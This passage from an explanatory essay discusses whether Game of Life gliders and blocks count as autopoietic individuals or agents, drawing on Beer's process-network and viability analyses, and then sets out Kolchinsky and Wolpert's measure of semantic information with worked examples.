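This is weaker than the claim that a glider produces everything it consists of. In the step shown, the glider takes in four new off cells, at (2,1) and along row 6. Processes in the surroundings had kept those cells off before the glider arrived. The glider also leaves four cells behind, at (5,1) and along row 1. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul call components that a glider sheds "waste" in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*. Bacteria also take in outside material, so that alone is no objection. But a bacterium turns sugar into parts of itself, whereas the new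 off cells become part of the glider without changing.

The off cells have to belong to the glider because the on cells do not enclose anything, so they could not form a boundary by themselves. The on cells also depend on the off cells. Cell (4,3) has three on neighbours and would turn off if any of its other five neighbours were also on. Any on cell needs some off neighbours, because a cell with eight on neighbours cannot survive.

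The off cells also shield the on cells. All eight neighbours of an on cell lie within the glider, so nothing outside can affect whether that cell survives the next step. An outside change has to alter the boundary first, which it can do within one step because off cells at the edge have neighbours outside. For example, when cell (4,2) turns on again, one of its inputs is (5,1), which the glider has just left behind. If something else had turned (5,1) on, (4,2) would have had four on neighbours and stayed off. The boundary therefore works like a membrane that some influences can cross.

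On these grounds, Beer concludes that the glider satisfies the boundary condition. The on cells do need the boundary, but it is less clear that they maintain it. An off cell in empty space stays off, so most of the boundary cells would have been off even without the glider. Beer's links record which products serve as inputs, but not whether the result would have been different without them. By the same standard, a patch of empty grid has a closed network, because each off cell is an input to the processes that keep its neighbours off. Only the boundary condition rules the patch out, since nothing sets it apart from the rest of the empty grid.

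### A block compared with a rock

Beer concluded in 2015 that blocks, blinkers and gliders all satisfy both conditions. The block is the hardest case to accept because nothing in it ever changes. It is unclear what a block could be producing, and one might think it no more autopoietic than a rock.

A block has four on cells surrounded by twelve off cells, so its network has sixteen processes, all of them maintenance processes. Gaul counts 100 links between them. Each of the four central processes enables nine processes, including its own successor. Each of the eight along the sides enables six, and each of the four at the corners enables four, which gives 36 + 48 + 16 = 100.

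These links show that the comparison with a rock is not quite right. Each on cell in a block depends on the other three to stay on. Switching off one cell leaves its place with three on neighbours, so it comes back on at the next step. Switching off two makes the whole block vanish. If half of a rock is removed, the other half remains and the missing half does not grow back. The block is also a better candidate for autopoiesis than the yeast network that Marshall and colleagues analysed, which needed no maintenance because none of its parts could decay.

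Whether the block counts as autopoietic still depends on what counts as the same component. Gaul says that components in this chemistry last only one step before a process transforms them. On that reading, the rule produces every on cell anew at each step, so a block that looks static is continuously producing itself. Conway's rule is equally consistent with treating an on cell that stays on as a single component that persists. The block's cells would then depend on one another without producing anything, and the block would fail a definition based on self-production.

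The other two patterns, blinkers and gliders, switch two cells on and two off at every step, so they contain production and destruction however one counts components. The case for them is therefore stronger than the case for the block.

If Beer is right that the block is autopoietic, autopoiesis is also very common. Turney assumes that the same conclusion applies to every pattern that stays fixed, repeats or travels, though he says that nobody has proved this. When he wrote, enthusiasts had catalogued 159,347 types of these patterns. Their census started from nearly 19 trillion random arrangements of 16 by 16 cells and found that each left an average of 21.8 patterns. The block was the most frequent type. A definition that admits all of these patterns can still distinguish a block from a scatter of cells about to disappear, but it has little to do with whether a system acts, as an agent must.

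### Choices that the rules leave open

An analyst who follows Beer's method has to make several decisions that the physics does not determine, such as how to classify processes. Biehl reports five classes in Beer's construction, while Beer and colleagues later used four. This choice does not affect closure, because the links between processes depend only on their inputs and products and would be the same however the processes were labelled.

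Choosing which arrangements count as the same pattern matters more. Gaul gives an example from a variant of the game in which each cell responds to a larger neighbourhood. On cells outside a block disturb it, and it gains two on cells before returning to its normal shape one step later. The intermediate arrangement could count as a state of the block or as an interruption of it, and the two choices lead to different networks. Gaul includes only arrangements that occur in an empty universe, together with their rotations and reflections. A glider has 16 of these, because it has two forms, each with a mirror image, and each of those can face in four directions. He admits that such choices are somewhat arbitrary, but argues that any of the resulting networks is acceptable as long as it is autopoietic.

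Biehl describes a strict criterion of identity and two alternatives. Under the strict one, a pattern stops being the same individual when its closure fails, even if closure later returns, so a block that lost one cell and regrew it would be a new block. Under the first alternative, the potential for closure is enough, so the repaired block could be the old one. Under the second, it is enough that some closed organisation persists, even if it differs from the original. If a collision turned a glider into a block with no break in closure, the block would be the same individual as the glider.

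The method also lacks a rule for deciding how many individuals there are. Suppose two blocks sit side by side with a single column of off cells between them. Both remain stable, and the four cells in the gap that touch one block also touch the other, so they belong to both boundaries. Each block still has its own closed network and boundary, but the pair also has a closed network, connected through the shared cells, and a surrounding ring of off cells. Beer's two conditions therefore allow either one individual or two. Albantakis's measure was designed for such cases, and it compares overlapping candidates and keeps at most one.

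Gaul's reply works if the aim is to show that some description of a glider is autopoietic. It answers Barandiaran and his co-authors less well, because they require that an agent distinguish itself from its surroundings without an observer's help. Gaul gives the observer a role, which is to abstract an organisation from a structure. One structure can realise many organisations, much as one animal is a particular dog, a dog and a mammal. Once the observer has fixed a description, the rules of the game determine whether closure holds, without further judgement.

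### A universe without energy

The Game of Life has no equivalent of conservation of matter, which is one difference from chemistry that matters for a theory of living things. A production process makes an on cell where there was none and uses nothing up. One cell can be an input to nine processes at once, whereas a molecule consumed by one reaction is no longer available to another. The Game of Life also has no energy. A bacterium has to find food to keep its reactions going, but a glider in an empty universe continues forever without any. The glider could not be an autonomous agent in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's sense, because they reserve that term for systems that maintain themselves away from thermodynamic equilibrium.

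*Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) places gliders at perhaps the most abstract end of computational work on autopoiesis. Dorin (1996), in *Computer Based Life*, accepts autopoiesis as the definition of life only when it is chemical and occurs in physical space, and Gaul notes that Maturana himself came to think autopoiesis could exist only among molecules. Beer does not claim that gliders are alive. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (2020), he describes a living system as an autopoietic system that operates in the physical world, which gliders do not.

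Beer defends the Game of Life as a toy model for sharpening intuitions and developing concepts and mathematical tools that researchers could later apply to more realistic systems. Gaul has moved towards such systems by extending the analysis to larger neighbourhoods and then to continuous space, though he leaves thermodynamics for later work.

One benefit of the toy model is that "glider" now has a meaning exact enough to calculate with. Beer considers a random grid in which each cell is on with probability $p$. A glider requires 5 particular cells to be on and 17 to be off, and it has 16 possible arrangements, so the expected number of gliders per cell of the grid is

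$$16\,p^5(1-p)^{17}$$

This is highest when $p = 5/22$, or about 0.23, the proportion of on cells in a glider. At that value, a grid of 100 by 100 cells contains 1.2 gliders on average by chance. The calculation depends on counting the off cells. If only the five on cells counted, the factor $(1-p)^{17}$ would disappear, and a grid with every cell on would appear to be full of gliders.

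## What a glider can survive, and how far the autopoietic account reaches

Beer's two conditions describe how a glider persists in an empty universe. When other on cells are nearby, they can change what happens at its boundary. Most of these disturbances destroy the glider, but some only change its course. Maturana and Varela called the set of interactions that a system can undergo without losing its identity its *cognitive domain*. They applied the term to anything autopoietic, with or without a nervous system, so "cognitive" implies much less here than it usually does.

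### Destroying a glider and turning it round

The glider from the previous section was moving down and to the right. Suppose that cell (2,1), just outside its boundary, is also on. Cell (3,2) then has four on neighbours instead of three, so it does not turn on. One step later only four on cells remain, and two steps after that the glider has been replaced by a stable ring of six on cells.

Now suppose that three cells to the right of the glider are on as well. A `+` marks an on cell outside the glider.

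```
              before             after
column     1 2 3 4 5 6       1 2 3 4 5 6
row 1      . o o o . .       . . . . . .
row 2      + o # o o +       . . o o o .
row 3      o o o # o .       . o o # o .
row 4      o # # # o +       . o # # o o
row 5      o o o o o +       . o # o # o
row 6      . . . . . .       . o o o o o
```

After one step the four extra cells are off, and the glider has reversed direction and is heading up and to the left. Cell (2,1) is fatal by itself but harmless in combination with the others, so whether a glider survives depends on the whole arrangement of cells around it.

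In 2014 Beer tested all $2^{24}$ (16,777,216) arrangements of the 24 cells that surround a glider, with every cell further out switched off. A glider alternates between two forms, which he calls the wedge (the "before" pattern above) and the rocket (the "after" pattern).

| Form | Arrangements it survives | Of these, same next state as in empty space | Share that destroy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 72,440 | 8,320 | 99.57% |
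| Rocket | 22,496 | 15,456 | 99.87% |

The arrangements a glider can survive fall into six classes according to the change they produce in it. Arrangements in the same class leave the glider in the same state, so they can't be told apart from its state afterwards. In this limited sense, a glider distinguishes six kinds of surroundings.

A glider that survives one step may not survive the next, because the glider and its surroundings keep changing each other. Maturana and Varela called this mutual influence *structural coupling*. Of the 72,440 arrangements that a wedge survives for one step, only 4,458 still leave a glider after two steps, and 2,241 after more than ten. *Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2019) maps both sides of the coupling for very small universes. One graph shows how the glider responds to its environment, and another shows how the environment responds to the glider. Together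 they give every "life" that a glider could have there.

### From the network to the limits of survival

Testing every arrangement shows what a glider survives, but not why. Beer and colleagues (2024) derive the same responses from the network of processes that makes up the glider.

At the glider's boundary, a process can depend on cells outside the glider. A *partial process* leaves those cells unspecified. For example, whether cell (3,2) of the wedge turns on depends on the outside cell (2,1), and one partial process covers both possibilities.

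Beer replaced the boundary processes of a glider in empty space with partial ones and traced what follows in different surroundings. The resulting *general glider organisation* has 352 processes and 5,912 dependency links. The 352 processes come from the glider's 16 arrangements, which have 22 cells each. The loop of 88 processes in the previous section covered only a glider travelling undisturbed in one direction. Of the 352 processes, 32 produce the waste that a glider sheds. They enable no other processes in the network, so they don't belong to the closed part.

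The next step recovers the glider's shape from the network, which lists processes and links but no positions on the grid. Each process specifies how its nine cells lie relative to one another, and each link specifies which of those nine cells a product becomes. An algorithm uses these constraints to fit the processes together, producing 16 separate pieces, one for each arrangement of the glider.

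Beer and colleagues then merge all the links from one piece to another into a single arrow. The resulting *interaction graph* shows every change of arrangement a glider can undergo and the class of surroundings that causes it. The graph is identical to the one Beer obtained by testing every arrangement. This agreement is more a check on the method than a new prediction, because Beer built the network by following gliders through different surroundings. But it shows that the network contains all the information needed to work out how a glider can respond.

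The last step is to find the limits of survival. A moving glider moves into some of the 24 cells around it, and the next states of those cells depend on another ring of 32 cells. Beer and colleagues therefore consider the glider's 22 cells plus both rings, 78 cells in all, which have $2^{78}$ possible configurations.

| Configuration of the 78 cells | Number |
|---|---|
| Contains a glider that will exist at the next step | 183,360,743,800,832 |
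| Contains a glider that is about to perish | 143,876,619,822,432,256 |
| Contains no glider at its centre | 302,231,310,843,676,727,443,456 |

The glider's *viability region* consists of the first row, which is its interior, and the second, which is its boundary. About 0.13 per cent of the configurations that contain a glider are in the interior. Beer's 2014 counts give a higher figure, about 0.28 per cent, when the two forms are combined, probably because he kept the outer ring off. Cells that are on in that ring can disrupt the area the glider is moving into.

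Neither percentage is a glider's chance of survival in an ordinary game, because the count gives every configuration equal weight. On average, half the surrounding cells are on, which is extremely crowded. In an empty universe the glider always survives. Being in the interior guarantees survival for only one more step. A glider heading for a block stays in the interior until just before the collision destroys it.

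A configuration without a glider can also turn into one with a glider. Beer studied how glider density changes over time in universes that start from random configurations, and explained the changes by the rates at which gliders appear, persist and break up.

### Limits that no modeller imposes

In most models of living cells, the researcher assumes that the cell exists and adds a rule for when it dies. *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology* (McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer, 2026) reviews such models. In some tumour models, tissue dies when oxygen falls below a threshold. In a simulation of *E. coli* colonies exposed to antibiotics, a bacterium dies when a hole in its wall grows past a critical size. The paper calls such limits *extrinsic*. The glider's limit is *intrinsic*, because Conway's rule already determines which configurations still contain a glider one step later.

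In a model with an imposed oxygen threshold, the equations allow a cell to reach the threshold and return. A glider on the boundary of its viability region cannot recover, because the boundary consists of exactly those configurations in which no glider exists at the next step.

It also complicates "essential variables", the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's term for quantities, such as body temperature, that an organism must keep within limits. A modeller usually fixes the list of these variables in advance, but for a glider the list changes at each step and includes cells outside the glider. For a wedge to continue on its usual course, the cell at (2,1) has to be off, but the five cells directly behind the glider can take any values.

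An "intrinsic" definition still depends partly on the observer, who chooses the criterion of identity. Beer and colleagues use the strict criterion, under which a glider that broke up and re-formed one step later would count as destroyed. A looser criterion would move some configurations from the boundary to the interior.

### Three kinds of fragility

Only something that can fall apart has intrinsic limits. Enactive theorists, who build on Maturana and Varela's work to explain cognition, call this vulnerability *precariousness*. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, and illustrate each with a glider. Systemic fragility means that the whole individual can disintegrate into the medium from which it emerged. When a glider disintegrates, the grid remains and the same rule still applies to every cell.

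For each kind, Beer and Di Paolo ask which aspects of a system its definition hardwires and which emerge and so need continual upkeep. In the Game of Life, the grid and the rule are hardwired. Cells never wear out, and an off cell with three on neighbours always turns on. In a bacterium, the enzymes that carry out the reactions decay, and the bacterium has to replace them. A glider can fall apart as a whole, but far less of what it depends on can fail than in a bacterium. In the tumour models, even the cell's existence is hardwired, until the added rule removes it.

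Some enactive writers think precariousness requires more than a tendency to decay. According to *Pregnant Agencies*, organisms are precarious because they have to produce themselves from outside material and keep themselves distinct from the outside, and too much of either would destroy them. A glider does not face this conflict, because it uses up nothing from its surroundings.

Interrupting a system's continuing activity can test whether the system depends on it. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* describes such an experiment on growing neural cellular automata, grids in which a trained neural network updates the cells. The pattern on the grid keeps fluctuating even when nothing disturbs it. Suppressing small updates linked to these fluctuations made the pattern less able to recover from damage. The same activity seems to contribute to both maintenance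 and repair, although the researchers trained the network to produce the pattern.

### Whether a glider is an agent

Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that autopoiesis alone does not make an agent. It only distinguishes existing from not existing, whereas an organism can also be ill, tired or underfed. He proposed that an agent also needs *adaptivity*. An adaptive system can tell, at least when it is close to the limits of its viability, whether a change brings it closer to those limits or takes it further away, and it can act to turn the first kind of change into the second. A starving bacterium that swims towards sugar is a standard example. *Pregnant Agencies* regards this capacity as the step from physical and chemical interaction to a perspective on the world.

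Some readings of adaptivity are more demanding than Di Paolo's definition, which doesn't mention an internal model and is already hard for a glider to satisfy. *Cognition from life* connects adaptivity with anticipation, which the biologist Robert Rosen defined as acting on the predictions of an internal model.

Beer first responded, in 2014, that different survivable surroundings leave a glider in different states, and that those states differ in what they can withstand next. A glider in its wedge form survives more than three times as many arrangements of its surroundings as one in its rocket form, so an observer could say that some states are better for a glider than others. But an undisturbed glider alternates between the two forms whether or not anything threatens it, so the difference in robustness doesn't show that the glider regulates anything.

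The 2024 paper raises the problem that a glider has no access to the limits of its own viability. The outer ring of 32 cells helps determine whether the glider is about to perish, but those cells cannot affect it until it is too late. Beer and colleagues do not think adaptivity requires access to these limits. In other simulations, agents stayed viable by responding to a substitute for the variable that mattered, though their behaviour could be more fragile. Bacteria similarly respond to the concentration of sugar outside them rather than to how close they are to death.

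Gaul objects to the definition itself. A glider's viability region already reflects everything the glider can do, so no further action could change its position relative to the limits. A system that survives by adapting was on a path to survival from the start. We can say it turned away from death only if we leave part of the system out when describing where it was heading, then bring that part back as the regulator. Gaul thinks this division reflects what an observer wants to explain. He reserves "adaptivity" for behaviour that avoids situations in which, by the observer's reckoning, the system would otherwise have perished. For him, a system can be close to the limits only in the sense that it has little time left.

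The argument succeeds against the idea that a system can escape its own dynamics, but Di Paolo's account does not depend on that idea. In a bacterium, the division between the regulator and the rest is more than a convenience, because mutants that cannot steer towards food still grow in a rich broth, where food is everywhere. We can therefore compare bacteria with and without the steering system to measure how much it helps. We cannot do the same for a glider, because it stops being a glider if any of its 22 cells is removed.

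The four outside cells and Conway's rule would have turned the glider round even if a block had been behind it, so the turn was not a retreat from an obstacle, though it might look like one. By the requirements of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and their colleagues, a glider has a good claim to individuality. It also has a minimal norm, since it can cease to exist. But it does not alter its coupling to the environment in ways that help it persist, so it is an individual but not an agent. Beer's account explains individuality much better than it explains agency.

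### Larger neighbourhoods and continuous space

Gaul's first extension is to *Larger than Life*, a family of games in which each cell responds to neighbours up to a chosen distance away. In one of these, Bosco's rule, the distance is 5, so each cell is at the centre of an 11-by-11 square of 121 cells. An off cell turns on if 34 to 45 cells in its square are on, and an on cell stays on if 33 to 57 are on, counting itself. A six-by-six block of on cells is stable under this rule. Each cell in the block has all 36 on cells within reach, enough to stay on, while a cell just outside the block has at most 30, too few to turn on.

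In his thesis, Gaul applied Beer's method to blocks, blinkers and "bugs", the moving patterns that correspond to gliders. He computed process networks for them and derived the cognitive domain and viability limits of each. An ordinary block can only remain a block or disintegrate, while one blinker has three classes of survivable surroundings and one bug has four.

The main obstacle is the number of viable structures, which Gaul, in *Autopoiesis in RealLife Euclidean Automata*, estimates grows as the exponential of a polynomial in the neighbourhood distance if temporarily disturbed forms are included. He suggests replacing the list of survivable surroundings with limits on density. For the six-by-six block, one need only count the on cells within reach of each boundary cell and check whether the count falls in the range that would turn that cell on.

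If the distance increases while the cells shrink in proportion, the limit is *RealLife*, in which space is continuous but time still advances in steps. A pattern there has infinitely many processes, so in his thesis Gaul replaces the network with a graphon, the limit of ever larger networks. He gives evidence that the networks of blocks in Larger than Life converge to this graphon. Mathematicians have proved that stable blocks exist in RealLife. When Gaul wrote his earlier paper, nobody had proved that oscillating or moving patterns exist there, and he warned that they might not repeat exactly.

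In *Lenia*, space, time and the values of cells are all continuous, so a computer can only approximate it. Davis (2024), in *Non-Platonic Autopoiesis of a Cellular Automaton Glider in Asymptotic Lenia*, simulated a glider in a variant of Lenia and found that a finer approximation, which would normally be better, could destroy it. The glider lasted for 100 updates with a time step of 0.2, but disappeared sooner with either a coarser step of 0.26 or a finer step of 0.17. Making the spatial grid too fine could also destroy it. Earlier work had suggested that gliders in this variant would probably not have this problem.

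Such a glider persists in the simulation but apparently not in the continuous equations that the simulation approximates. Deriving its viability limits would require treating the time step and the grid as part of its physics. Davis judged survival by whether the total of all cell values stayed between 0.9 and 1.3 times its starting value, an extrinsic criterion in the sense above. He did not derive a network of processes.

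### What is missing for chemistry

Beer's group has not yet derived an intrinsic limit for a chemical model. The 2024 paper mentions several simulations of self-maintaining protocells, including Varela, Maturana and Uribe's, and says that nobody had worked out the viability limits of any of them. In their 2026 review, McShaffrey and colleagues still describe cellular automata such as the Game of Life as the furthest the method has reached.

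They see two ways forward. One is to study protocells in reaction-diffusion models, where chemicals react and spread through continuous space. These models are closer to real chemistry, but reactions occur at every point, so researchers would first have to decide what counts as a single process. The other is to simulate separate particles that move and react, so that processes can still be counted. Either way, researchers would also have to account for energy, which the Game of Life lacks.

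The group has made more progress with extrinsic limits. In *viability space decomposition*, the researcher specifies the range of states in which a cell counts as alive and then finds the paths that just touch the edge of that range without crossing it. Tracing those paths backwards in time gives a surface that separates states from which the cell will recover from states in which it is alive but certain to die. McShaffrey and Beer have applied the method to a model of enzymes in two interdependent pathways, among others. The method defines precisely when a cell is in danger, which the one-step boundary of a glider does not, but the researcher has to supply the limits of life.

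Some experiments on real cells support the idea that those limits come from the cell's own network. McShaffrey and colleagues cite work suggesting that dormant yeast spores die as they gradually lose the ability to express genes. They also cite evidence that cells can recover after the outer membranes of their mitochondria become porous, provided that enough mitochondria survive to repopulate the cell. Biologists had thought that cells could not recover from this. But neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, can stay active for a while after expelling their own DNA, so gene expression cannot be essential to every living cell at every moment. Beer could list every process in a glider and follow every link between them, but biologists do not yet know which processes to include for a cell.

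## Semantic information: what a system must know about its surroundings to persist

Beer could say which surroundings a glider survives, but a glider, unlike a bacterium, does not use information about its surroundings to steer. A bacterium stays alive partly because its movements match the location of its food, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure how much of that match it needs to survive. They call any statistical correlation between two systems *syntactic information*, and the part that a system needs to keep existing *semantic information*.

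### Meaning without an assigned goal or a history

A rock's temperature changes with the weather, so it carries information about the weather, but that information means nothing to the rock. Economists and statisticians usually separate useful from useless information by assigning a goal. For example, knowing tomorrow's share prices is useful to a trader because it increases their profit. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept such measures for their intended purposes, but object that the scientist chooses the goal, so the information has meaning for the scientist and not necessarily for the system. Albantakis had the same doubt about her animats.

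Philosophers of biology often use evolution to explain meaning, an approach known as *teleosemantics*. A frog snaps at small black spots because such spots were usually flies in its ancestors' surroundings, and catching flies helped those ancestors reproduce. On this view, a black spot means "fly" to the frog. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject this approach because it does not apply to anything that natural selection did not shape, such as a newly synthesised cell. It also makes meaning depend on the past. If chance assembled an exact copy of the frog, the copy would catch flies just as well, but the spots would mean nothing to it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert want a measure that depends only on how a system and its surroundings behave. *The Natural Philosophy of Economic Information* is a later attempt to fit their measure into an evolutionary account, so not everyone regards the two approaches as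 rivals.

The semantic information approach builds on the idea, from earlier work on autonomous agents, that self-maintenance is a system's own goal. Evolutionary success is a different standard. In *The Physics of Life*, Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) discuss populations that grow faster when their members' traits suit a changing environment. In such populations, the mutual information between a cue and the environment determines how much the cue can raise the maximum growth rate. They treat this "fitness value of information" as a special kind of semantic information, with growth in place of survival.

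### What the analyst has to choose

The measure requires a rule for how the system and its environment change together, along with several choices that the rule does not determine. The table shows these choices for a bird that has stored food in a forest.

| Choice | For the bird |
|---|---|
| Division into system and environment | the bird; the forest |
| Timescale, $\tau$ | one year |
| Initial distribution | birds that have just hidden food, each in its own forest |
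| Viability function | how little the birds' states have spread out after a year |
| Measure of correlation | mutual information between bird and forest at the start |
| Way of scrambling it | giving the birds other forests |

The timescale has to suit the system. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest one between 100 milliseconds, about the fastest reaction time, and 100 years.

The viability function measures how far the system still exists at time $\tau$. They use the negative entropy of the system's final distribution:

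$$V(p_{X_\tau}) = -S(p_{X_\tau}) = \sum_{x_\tau} p(x_\tau)\log_2 p(x_\tau)$$

where $X_\tau$ is the state of the system at time $\tau$. The reason for using entropy is that there are far more ways to be dead than alive. By one estimate they cite, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of about $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$. If a distribution spreads over a large part of the possible states, very little of it can fall within the small set $A$ in which the system can still maintain itself. Approximately,

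$$p(X\in A) \;\le\; \frac{\log_2|X| - S(p_X)}{\log_2|X| - \log_2|A|}$$

where $|X|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states. Suppose a system has $2^{100}$ possible states, of which $2^{10}$ are viable. If its entropy is 55 bits, its chance of being viable is at most about 45/90, or one half. Low entropy is therefore necessary for a good chance of survival, though it is not sufficient.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function too. They argue that it still differs from an assigned goal, because it applies to every physical system and almost any other goal requires the system to keep existing. In *Causal Leverage Density*, Bartlett (2024) uses no viability function and instead measures how erasing information changes the system's future trajectories. This measure is simpler, but it can count information as semantic even if that information doesn't affect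 survival.

### Scrambling all of the information

Let $X_0$ and $Y_0$ be the states of the system and the environment at the start. *Full scrambling* replaces their joint distribution with $\hat p^{\text{full}}(x_0,y_0) = p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$ and leaves the dynamics unchanged. The *value of information* is the difference this makes to viability at time $\tau$:

$$\Delta V = V(p_{X_\tau}) - V(\hat p^{\text{full}}_{X_\tau}) = S(\hat p^{\text{full}}_{X_\tau}) - S(p_{X_\tau})$$

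Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate this with rocks, hurricanes and birds. Moving rocks between fields hardly affects how many of them crumble to dust within a year, so the value of information is very low for a rock. It is also low for a hurricane, which can get its energy from any warm ocean under a cool atmosphere. Hurricanes swapped between such places in the summertime Caribbean will be in much the same condition an hour later. But a bird moved to an unfamiliar forest cannot find the food it hid and is more likely to die, even if the new forest contains just as much hidden food, because the bird's memory no longer matches its surroundings.

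The result for hurricanes depends on the initial distribution. Scrambling redraws each hurricane's surroundings from that distribution, which here contains only warm sea. If it also included land, with hurricanes only over the sea, scrambling would move some of them onto land, where they would weaken. Over a day or two, the match between hurricanes and warm water could then appear valuable, even though no hurricane had steered towards warm water.

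### Finding the bits that matter

The value of information does not show which information affects survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system that has 1 bit of information about which of two places contains food and 1,000 bits about irrelevant features of its surroundings. Full scrambling destroys all 1,001 bits, although only the bit about food affects survival.

They therefore also consider partial scrambling. A *coarse-graining* $\phi$ sorts the states of the environment into groups, and the intervention removes the system's information about differences within a group:

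$$\hat p^{\phi}(x_0\mid y_0) = p(x_0\mid\phi(y_0))$$

The system still has $I(X_0;\phi(Y_0))$ bits of information about which group the environment is in. Giving every state its own group changes nothing, while putting all the states in a single group produces full scrambling.

The *optimal intervention* is the one that retains the fewest bits without changing the system's viability. The number of bits it retains is the *amount of semantic information*:

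$$I_{\text{sem}} = \min_{\phi}\, I(X_0;\phi(Y_0)) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V(\hat p^{\phi}_{X_\tau}) = V(p_{X_\tau})$$

*Semantic efficiency* is the amount of semantic information divided by the total initial mutual information between system and environment. It lies between 0 and 1, and is about 0.001 for the system with 1,001 bits. The *semantic content* of a system's state is the probability of each state of the environment, given that system state, after the optimal intervention. For the bird, it would include the probability of each hiding place, given the state of the bird's memory.

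### A food-seeking agent

Kolchinsky and Wolpert give an example with five locations in a row, where food is equally likely to be in any of them. An agent starts in location 3 with an internal "target" that correctly records where the food is. At each step it moves towards its target, and it eats if it comes within one location of the food. Its satiation level starts at 5 and falls by one at every step without food. At zero the agent dies, and its chance of ever leaving the dead state is around $10^{-34}$. They measure viability after five steps, when an agent that has found no food will have just died.

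At the start, the agent has $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32, bits of information about the food, but it does not need all of them. If the food is in location 2, 3 or 4, it is already within reach, and the agent will eat immediately whatever its target. The optimal intervention therefore puts these three locations in one group and leaves locations 1 and 5 separate. The groups have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, so the information that remains is

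$$I_{\text{sem}} = \tfrac15\log_2 5 + \tfrac35\log_2\tfrac53 + \tfrac15\log_2 5 \approx 0.46 + 0.44 + 0.46 \approx 1.37\text{ bits}$$

Any further grouping would reduce viability. For example, if location 1 joined the middle group, an agent whose food was in location 1 might target location 4 and starve. Semantic efficiency is 1.37/2.32, or about 0.6.

The semantic content of the agent's state can be vaguer than its target. An agent whose target is location 2 has an exact record of where the food is, but after the optimal intervention, the same state indicates only that the food is in location 2, 3 or 4, with equal probability. The state therefore carries $\log_2(5/3)$, or 0.74, bits of semantic information. An agent whose target is location 1 needs to know that the food is exactly there, so its state carries the full 2.32 bits. The average over all five targets is again 1.37 bits.

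The value of information is about 22.1 bits, but this figure depends heavily on the entropy assigned to the dead states. Each state in the model stands for many microscopic arrangements, so the total entropy has to include the spread within each state. Kolchinsky and Wolpert set this spread at zero for every living state and 100 bits for the dead ones. A fully scrambled agent starves if the food is at one end of the row (probability 2/5) and its target is not one of the two locations at that end (probability 3/5). So 24 per cent of scrambled agents starve, while agents that know where the food is almost never do. At 100 bits per death, the difference is roughly 24 bits. The full calculation gives 22.1 because it also includes food that disappears before the agent reaches it and the spread of agents over their other states. If the dead states had 200 bits, the value would roughly double, but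 the amount of semantic information would still be 1.37 bits.

### Misused and redundant information

In a second version of the model, the agent moves away from its target. When the food is at one end of the row, an agent that knows this walks to the other end and starves. An agent whose information has been scrambled sometimes walks into the food by accident. The value of information is therefore negative, at about −13.7 bits.

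Kolchinsky and Wolpert see this as a strength of the measure, since philosophers often require that anything with meaning can also be mistaken. However, the agent's record of the food is perfectly accurate and the agent uses it badly, so the measure captures misuse more directly than false belief. The amount of semantic information is still 1.37 bits, because it includes every bit that changes viability in either direction. One therefore needs both the amount and the value to tell whether a system benefits from what it knows.

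The optimal intervention is not always unique. Suppose a bird has hidden food in a northern and a southern wood, and in each wood the food is equally likely to be in either of two trees. The bird remembers the right tree in each wood, which is 2 bits. It needs only one meal, and if it finds nothing in the north it has time to try the south. Let its viability be its chance of eating. It will certainly eat if it keeps either memory, but if it loses both, it goes hungry a quarter of the time. The amount of semantic information is therefore 1 bit, but that bit can be about either wood, because two interventions are optimal. One preserves only the northern memory and the other only the southern one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert interpret such ties as a sign that the system has redundant sources of semantic information.

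### What a bit costs

Because viability is negative entropy, both the benefit and the cost of information can be expressed in bits. By Landauer's principle, reducing the entropy of a system by one bit releases at least $k_BT\ln 2$ of heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature this is about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules. Creating a correlation between two independent systems reduces their joint entropy by exactly their mutual information, so the work required is at least

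$$W_{\min} = k_BT\ln 2\cdot I(X_0;Y_0)$$

A system could have used the same work to lower its own entropy by $I(X_0;Y_0)$ bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore compare that number with the value of the information, in a ratio they call the *thermodynamic multiplier*:

$$\kappa = \frac{\Delta V}{I(X_0;Y_0)}$$

For the food-seeking agent, the ratio of the information's value to the minimum required to acquire it is 22.1/2.32, or about 9.5. For the food-avoiding agent, it is −5.9. Bits that make no difference to survival bring the ratio closer to zero, since they raise that minimum without adding value.

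In ordinary life the ratio can be enormous. Suppose a hamburger containing a million joules of free energy is in one of two places, and a person has time to visit only one. Without the one bit of information about where the hamburger is, the person will miss it half the time and lose 500,000 joules on average. At room temperature, that is enough energy to reduce entropy by more than $10^{26}$ bits.

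Kolchinsky and Wolpert do not claim that the system itself uses the minimum energy. The actual amount may be higher, and the environment or an experimenter may supply it. For an organism, one could try to count the molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, that it uses for sensing.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also warn that the comparison ignores energy constraints. It assumes that the interaction energy between system and environment is negligible, so that creating or destroying a correlation does not by itself require or release much energy. This assumption fails for two magnets stuck together. Their positions are closely correlated, and scrambling that correlation would mean pulling them apart, which takes work. Any change in what happened next might then come from the added energy rather than the lost information. They leave it to future work to define interventions that scramble information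 without adding or removing much energy.

### Stored and observed information

Everything so far concerns *stored* semantic information, which the system already has at the start. A bacterium gets most of its information about food by sensing as it swims. If it starts with no information about where the food is, its stored semantic information is zero, however well it finds food later. For such cases Kolchinsky and Wolpert define *observed* semantic information, using *transfer entropy* in place of the initial mutual information:

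$$T = \sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} I(Y_t;X_{t+1}\mid X_t)$$

Each term is the number of bits about the environment that enter the system's next state and were not already in its present state. If food is equally likely to be in place A or B, and the system registers which one at the first step, that step contributes 1 bit.

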